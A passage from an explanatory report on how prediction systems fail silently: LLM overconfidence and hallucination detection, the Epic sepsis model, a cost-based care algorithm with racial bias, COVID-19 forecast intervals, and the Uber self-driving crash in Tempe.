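These numbers were very poor probability estimates. Their Brier score was 0.351, while stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25 and stating 10% would have scored 0.093. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often gave high estimates because it treated a plausible first step as nearly a full proof. In the problem where it stated a 90% chance, the model reduced the question to a set of inequalities that it never managed to prove.

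The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician who had let it try only those 17 would have got nearly half of the solutions with a fifth of the attempts. Model A in the first section, by contrast, was perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank its answers at all. Past results can be used to correct probabilities that are too high or too low, but not to create a ranking where there is none.

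The AUROC is uncertain because there were only 9 successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9. The successes are also not independent, since one argument solved two of the problems and another solved three.

The study included only problems for which the model stated a chance above 50%, which probably exaggerated the overconfidence. If a model's estimates scatter around the true chances, keeping only those above 50% keeps more overestimates than underestimates, so their average is too high even if the estimates for all problems are right on average. Without problems below 50%, the study can't show how much of the gap this explains, or how the model would do on problems that a mathematician chose.

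### The effect of post-training

Base models are often well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. This is to be expected, because maximum likelihood training penalises a model for probabilities that don't match the text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and much worse calibration after it. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model gets rewards for its answers.

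*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Presenting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error. The effect varied a lot between models. Calibration error rose from 6% to 11% in total for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from 6% to 42% for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

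The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from a user. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on the method used to ask for their confidence. A developer can use this without retraining the model by presenting its answer as if the user had suggested it, then asking how likely it is to be right. In these tests, this lowered the calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average.

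The comparison covers all of post-training, including ordinary training on example answers, so it is harder to establish whether the rewards are the cause. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the models that assign the rewards often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that training on example answers tends to give calibrated confidence, while several reward-based methods lead to overconfidence. However, Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified training on examples, especially synthetic data, as a main cause of miscalibration.

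Developers usually train reasoning models with a lot of reinforcement learning, but on the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, five of these models had an average calibration error of 4%, compared with 15% for six chat models. Some of the chat models were older or smaller, so the difference may have other causes. Still, the result makes it unlikely that rewards always ruin calibration. The effect seems more likely to depend on which answers earn a reward. Rewarding only right answers is the same as giving a test with no credit for "I don't know".

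### Comparing repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. No single answer contained any sign of doubt, but the disagreement between them did. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known. The procedure is:

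1. Ask the same question N times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as one.
3. Calculate −(sum of p × log p), where p is the share of answers in each group.

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 6, 3 and 1, their semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0. A high value suggests that the answer is arbitrary.

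*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later methods that refine these steps. One estimates how many meanings a small sample has missed. Others replace the groups with graded similarities, so two nearly identical answers count as a smaller disagreement than two unrelated ones. CoCoA, a 2025 method, multiplies the model's uncertainty about the words of its answer by the average difference between that answer and the other samples.

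Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY compared 13 such methods on seven data sets and four models. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several data sets it was no better than guessing. The best method for each data set reached between 0.67 and 0.81, but no method was best everywhere.

The results are poor mainly because agreement measures only variance, and here only the variance between samples from one trained model. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the answer were right. Farquhar and colleagues had themselves distinguished such confident errors from the arbitrary ones that their method targets.

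The errors in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* should be easier to detect by repeated sampling. If the right answer has a probability of at least 20% at the deciding token, the chance that ten independent samples all miss it is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. On science questions, the larger models made far fewer errors that changed between samples, but their number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. As models improve, comparing samples may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

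They then tested how well four kinds of detector separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two data sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
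| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy did worse on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since all samples agree on them. The other three detectors also did worse, which is more informative because none of them compares samples. Even the model's internal activity looked more like that of a right answer when the error was self-consistent. The last row is for classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the same data set. These classifiers did worse on self-consistent errors when the test questions came from a different data set.

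Pawar and colleagues measured how often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. When a question produced a hallucination, all samples fell into one group 39% of the time on a set of ambiguous trivia questions and 99% of the time on summaries of financial texts. The higher figure is probably inflated, because two summaries that differ only in one amount are so similar overall that the method may group them together. A graded measure of similarity reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the same summaries, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, so the samples must have differed in some way.

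When all answers agree, token probabilities can sometimes help detect hallucinations. But depending on the data set, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations in such cases had lower token uncertainty than the typical answer without a hallucination, so neither disagreement between answers nor token uncertainty would have flagged them.

Rephrasing a question tests for a wider range of variation than repeating it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produced a confident wrong answer. Other researchers, including Farquhar and colleagues, use "confabulation" for errors that vary at random, which is nearly the opposite. About ten wordings were enough to get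 stable labels.

Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. Correction worked far better for semantic illusions than for confabulations. Confabulations are also the hardest to detect, and correcting them probably requires outside information or retraining.

The detectors also gave higher scores to answers in which the model admitted uncertainty than to confident errors. A test that counts "I'm not sure, but maybe 1982" as a hallucination therefore makes a detector look better at finding silent failures than it is. Only 35% of the hallucination papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 people who had written such papers. Of these, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

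A second model can help detect errors that sampling misses, provided that it makes different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer and combined a classifier trained on that model's internal activity with the original model's classifier. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

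Comparing models' answers may offer less protection for newer models on harder work. In Sánchez's audit, the six models tended to fail on the same questions. With the full collection of documents, at least four of the six failed on 47% of the questions that any model got wrong under the original grading, and on 14% under the corrected grading. Models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers, which a comparison would expose, but the audit did not measure how often they did.

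## Follow-up studies of prediction systems in use

A follow-up study checks predictions that people received in their work against what happened next. Researchers have done this for a widely used sepsis alarm, a score used to select patients for extra care, and forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States. Only the forecasts gave users a measure of uncertainty.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage from the body's extreme response to an infection. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 to 20 minutes the model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the record by a weight,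 adds up the results and converts the total into a risk of sepsis.

An assumption about what counts as sepsis caused the trouble. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when, but hospitals wanted it to find sepsis before clinicians did.

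*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores that Epic's model gave 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital against a clinical definition of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

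These counts also show that an alert was weak evidence of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the 6,971 stays with an alert and 5.4% of the 31,484 stays without one. The rate across all stays was 6.6%, so a low score gave little reason to worry less. Many of the correct alerts were also unnecessary, since only 183 of them, equal to 7% of all sepsis cases, were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

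The alert burden depends on how staff respond. If they checked each patient only at the first alert, they would check about eight patients for every case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would check 109 if they checked again each time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours. In the same article, Epic replied that the system had helped save thousands of lives and that the Michigan team had set a low threshold. The threshold can't explain the poor result, because the AUROC doesn't depend on it and a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. A score of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

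Doctors and nurses could see the false alarms, but they got no alert for the cases the model missed. The model gave a single number without an uncertainty interval, and an interval would probably not have helped. Epic had fitted the model to pooled data from three health care organisations, so the weights were probably quite precise. A narrow interval around the risk of billed sepsis would not have shown that billed sepsis was the wrong outcome to predict.

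### Predictions made after doctors had acted

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how far the model relied on what clinicians already suspected. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and measured the model's performance at three time cutoffs. The strictest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

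| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, alerts were right about as often as patients picked at random would be. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so most of the apparent success came after they had already acted.

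The table shows when the model performed well, but not why. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the data reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. This is plausible because the model's inputs included antibiotics. The AUROC also fell furthest when the team counted only predictions from before a blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis.

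But earlier predictions are also based on less data. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. So perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 came from the earlier timing and about 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Retraining the Epic model without the suspicious inputs would have been a more direct test.

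Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by the model's highest score before the cutoff, which probably also made the model look worse. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so the patients without sepsis had many more chances to get one high score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many researchers evaluate whole patients this way, and that published AUROCs for the model range from 0.47 to 0.83.

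The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple conditions were more common among patients. An alarm would be especially useful for these patients.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

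### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and organ damage. Each health system can train it on its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had done this training. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

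| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model did better than the original at all four systems, where the original had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Its performance also fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions from before clinicians acted, so it seems to have much less of the problem that Kamran and colleagues found. Because Epic changed the type of model, the target and the training data together, the study can't show which change helped.

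The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour (last row of the table), because the model's scores are unreliable during that time for patients without a blood count. In practice, those patients get no usable warning. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of all cases.

False alarms also remain common. For every case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 scores above the threshold. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

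Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. It calculated scores during 198,494 visits, but the clinicians never saw them. The researchers then applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits:

| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUROC | ECE |
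|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

An average calibration error of 0.05 is large when only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Assigning every patient a 2.9% risk would have given an error of zero. The scores are not meant to be probabilities, and a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even at the highest thresholds, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor who read the score as a percentage would be badly misled.

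The high AUROC also depends partly on easy cases. In about 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. A similar effect may explain part of the difference between the four health systems in the other study, because the two with the highest AUROCs had the shortest typical visits.

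Dutta and colleagues conclude that the revised model did not perform significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds for predictions made before antibiotics and blood cultures, but for predictions made before the first lactate test, the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell to 0.75. The drop is hard to interpret because a measure of alert precision improved at the same time, so the mix of patients may have changed.

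A warning can also come before the defined onset of sepsis but after doctors would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Among the cases the revised model caught, the median warning came 7.3 hours before onset at Michigan and 10.3 hours in Oregon, but only 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 at MetroHealth.

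Neither 2026 study tested whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from an Epic model. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff may have begun to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

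### A score that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The Epic model's target was a form of sepsis, but this algorithm's target was each patient's future health care costs, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims. Its use rested on the assumption that the patients who would cost the most were those who needed the most care.

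At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their doctor to consider the programme. Users saw the patient's score and some background information.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The averages for all the patients suggest how this came about:

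| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Health care cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Percentile of the algorithm's score | 50 | 52 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more, and the two groups' scores were almost the same. Black patients went to the emergency department more often and had fewer ordinary appointments.

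For cost, the algorithm was calibrated in both groups. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. With R for the score, C for cost and H for health, the finding was roughly

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] ≠ E[H | R, White]

Tests of the first equation cannot reveal a failure of the second. Suppose that hospitals spend $2,500 per condition on patients in group A but only $2,000 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. A patient from group A with five conditions costs $12,500, and a patient from group B with six costs $12,000. If the programme has one place left and a model predicts both costs exactly, the place goes to the healthier patient, whose predicted cost is higher. It would go to the patient from group B if an equally accurate model predicted the number of conditions instead.

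The cost model in this example has no errors, so its calibration, AUROC and coverage are all perfect. The members of a deep ensemble trained on costs would agree on both predictions, and conformal intervals would contain both costs. More data would make the cost predictions more precise but would not change the order of the two patients. These checks all use the recorded target as the truth, so the only way to find the mistake is to compare the scores with another measure of need.

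Researchers disagree about what to call this. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the term "label bias". *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the target and what it stood for, rather than to model bias in the usual sense, and holds that a conventional validity check would have approved the model. Both descriptions fit the definition of bias used here. The algorithm had little bias as a predictor of cost, but its error in measuring need would recur whenever someone retrained it on fresh cost data.

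Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure assumes selection by equal health, and a model with a better target might not reach it because the model would still make errors in predicting health. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate.

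The evidence about the cause is stronger here than for the sepsis model, because the researchers knew what the algorithm was trained to predict and could compare its scores with costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They showed that patients with equal scores were not equally sick, and that less money went to Black patients at the same level of illness. The researchers attribute the lower spending to unequal access to care, and the pattern of visits fits that explanation, but these records can't be used to separate the effects of insurance, distance, referral habits and trust in doctors.

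Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical of tools applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. But their study covers one hospital, and the size of the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

### COVID-19 forecasts when the trend turned

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from universities, companies and government groups in a common format. From August 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the Hub's combined forecasts of case numbers one to four weeks ahead, with 95% intervals. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of the teams' submitted forecasts.

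The 95% intervals were much too narrow when forecasts mattered most. Their coverage fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, coverage of the combined forecast for the states was below 50% even one week ahead. In the last forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, the reported numbers fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

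The models differed a lot, but 23 of the 26 assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would not change during the forecast period. Missing a turn in the trend can cause a large error. Suppose weekly cases have just fallen from 12,000 to 10,000. A model that projects the same rate of decline predicts about 4,800 cases in four weeks. If cases instead grow by 30% a week, they will reach about 28,600, about six times the forecast. A prediction interval based on the small errors of recent calm weeks would be far too narrow to include the actual number.

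The study did not test whether fixed behaviour caused the failures by changing that assumption and running the models again. Of the three models that allowed behaviour to change, only CU-select was among the six that beat a simple baseline both nationally and at state level. Allowing behaviour to change is evidently not enough, since a forecaster must also predict when and how it will change. Earlier case numbers also contained little information about the new variant involved in the Omicron wave.

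Combining models reduced errors that differed between them but, as with deep ensembles, not errors they all shared. The baseline used the latest week's number as its central forecast for the next four weeks, and only seven models beat it at state level. The Hub's combined forecast did at least as well as the baseline in every state. Individual models' 95% intervals covered as little as 23% of outcomes, and only one model, itself a combination, reached 90% coverage at national, state and county level. No model's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes.

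Unlike the errors of the two hospital systems, those of the forecasts became visible within months, because each interval gave a specific range that could be checked against weekly case numbers. The CDC's routine evaluation detected the low coverage in real time, and the agency stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because of repeated failures. That was a year after the failure in November 2020, and during that year people could use the forecasts to plan. An interval with poor coverage can be worse than no interval for someone who trusts it, but it makes the problem much easier to find.

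### Other epidemics and seasons

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports similar problems in forecasts from 13 teams in late 2020. The researchers registered their evaluation plan before the outcomes were known, so they could not later choose a measure that made the results look better. The prediction intervals were too narrow overall, and combined forecasts again did relatively well. Some models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only over shorter periods. Deaths may be easier to forecast because they lag behind cases, so many of the infections that lead to next week's deaths have already been reported.

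Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths had problems at turning points. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* looks separately at four periods of rapid change in the United States, from the summer of 2020 to the Delta wave. Across the waves, forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Because these errors go in opposite directions, they can cancel in an average over the whole pandemic.

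The same pattern occurred in forecasts of hospital admissions for flu. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered the following shares of outcomes:

| Season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% |

This is considerably better than the coverage of COVID-19 cases during the growth phases, though the table averages over calm and turbulent weeks. All but one of the evaluated models were overconfident. From October 2022 to January 2023, when admissions rose quickly and then peaked, only one model kept its coverage above 80%. It relied on human judgement and had submitted too few forecasts for the full evaluation. The paper suggests that calibration was poor partly because hospital admissions were a new target without comparable past data.

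Better coverage seems possible. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (2025) presents a method whose intervals had close to the stated coverage on the Hub's COVID-19 data for all the states, though coverage was slightly too low at levels of 80% and above. The test used only data available on each forecast date. But the method's designers, unlike the teams of 2020, already knew how the pandemic had gone, so a test on a future epidemic would be more convincing.

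### Outcomes that nobody recorded

All of these studies depend on records, and the cases missing from the records may be the ones that matter most. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics. If both the clinicians and the model miss a case, the model's low score counts as correct.

Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. Another 20 patients have unrecognised sepsis, and the model flags 5 of them. The model appears to catch 60% of cases but actually catches 65 of 120, or 54%. The study counts the 15 patients missed by both the doctors and the model as correct predictions, although they are the most serious silent failures.

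The other two systems have milder versions of this problem. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones. If Black patients have less access to doctors, their real burden of illness may be even higher than Obermeyer and colleagues found. The COVID-19 forecasts were for reported cases, which can rise or fall with changes in testing even if infections stay the same.

### Predictions that change what happens

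An accurate risk prediction can look wrong if it leads to effective treatment. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis unless they are treated early, and an alert prompts early treatment that prevents half of the cases. Only about 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If it were retrained on these outcomes, it would predict a lower risk for such patients, which would be correct only as long as they were still treated early.

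Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who would not otherwise have received them. If the patient also has signs of organ damage from another cause, the visit meets the definition of sepsis and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model.

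Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids both problems because nobody can react to the scores. But it can't show whether clinicians would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit. It also becomes impractical once a hospital depends on the system. The four health systems in the other 2026 study needed their alerts for patient care, so they could not switch them off for a comparison.

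Epidemic forecasts can have similar effects. If people see a forecast of rising cases and stay at home, the rise may be smaller than predicted. Lopez and colleagues mention that the public used the forecasts to guide personal decisions, but nobody has established how much this changed the case numbers. This effect is unlikely to explain the forecasts' failures in the growth phases, when the actual numbers were usually higher than predicted.

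### Systems that nobody has checked

These three systems are not a random sample, so they can't show how often deployed models fail. Researchers probably prefer to study systems that are widely used or already under suspicion. They also need access to the predictions, which companies often keep private. Obermeyer and colleagues could study the care score because they worked with a hospital that had the scores, the inputs and the outcomes for the same patients. Much of the early evidence on the Epic model comes from one university hospital whose researchers were interested in it.

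Many users never do such a check. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. Lopez and colleagues cite a review of published COVID-19 models, which found that half gave no probabilities and about a quarter had no performance evaluation. Where nobody compares predictions with outcomes, a silent failure can continue until it causes an accident or a loss too large to overlook.

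## Investigations of a fatal crash and a business loss

When a prediction system kills someone or loses hundreds of millions of dollars, investigators or shareholders demand an explanation. The resulting records can make it possible to trace a single error from the model to the damage, which follow-up studies of thousands of cases rarely allow. Two well-documented cases are a self-driving test car that hit a pedestrian in 2018 and a property company that paid too much for thousands of homes in 2021.

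### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 kilometres per hour (km/h), and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

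The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and tracked her until the crash.

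The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the typical goal of its class. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

Whenever the object's class changed, the software made a new prediction without using the object's earlier positions. A single position doesn't show which way an object is moving, so the new prediction depended only on the goal.

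| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
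| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road from the car's left. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software did not assign them the goal of crossing. It could predict their crossing only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB cites this omission as a reason for both the wrong predicted paths and the wrong classifications. Its effect on the paths is hard to isolate because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so it never applied its pedestrian rules to her. The table shows the effect of the resets and the lane-following goals much more directly.

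Uber knew that people cross roads this way. It trained its drivers with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators they had met real ones. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the missing goal was part of the design, so more driving could not correct it, just as more data cannot correct a misspecified model.

The published data include no confidence scores for the software's classifications, but the repeated changes of class were a sign that it had not reliably identified what it was tracking. The software could have slowed the car in response. Instead, it discarded the past positions that would have shown the woman crossing. The failure was silent for the employee because she got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

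### Braking, the employee and the company

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second. This allowed time for the software to rule out a false alarm and for the employee to take over, but the software did not alert her. If the car still could not avoid the crash within those limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

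A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of the braking design from that of the wrong predictions. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. A correct prediction at that moment could therefore have prevented the crash despite the braking design. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 22 metres away, and braking at once within the same limits would have lowered the impact speed from 63 km/h to perhaps 50 or 55 km/h.

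Stronger braking could still have helped at that point. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

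The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres away. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

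They also blamed Uber's safety practices. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown drivers using their phones. It had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

Uber later changed the software to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But the engineers knew which crash the new version had to avoid. They had also changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show which change would have been enough.

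### From a price forecast to a cash offer

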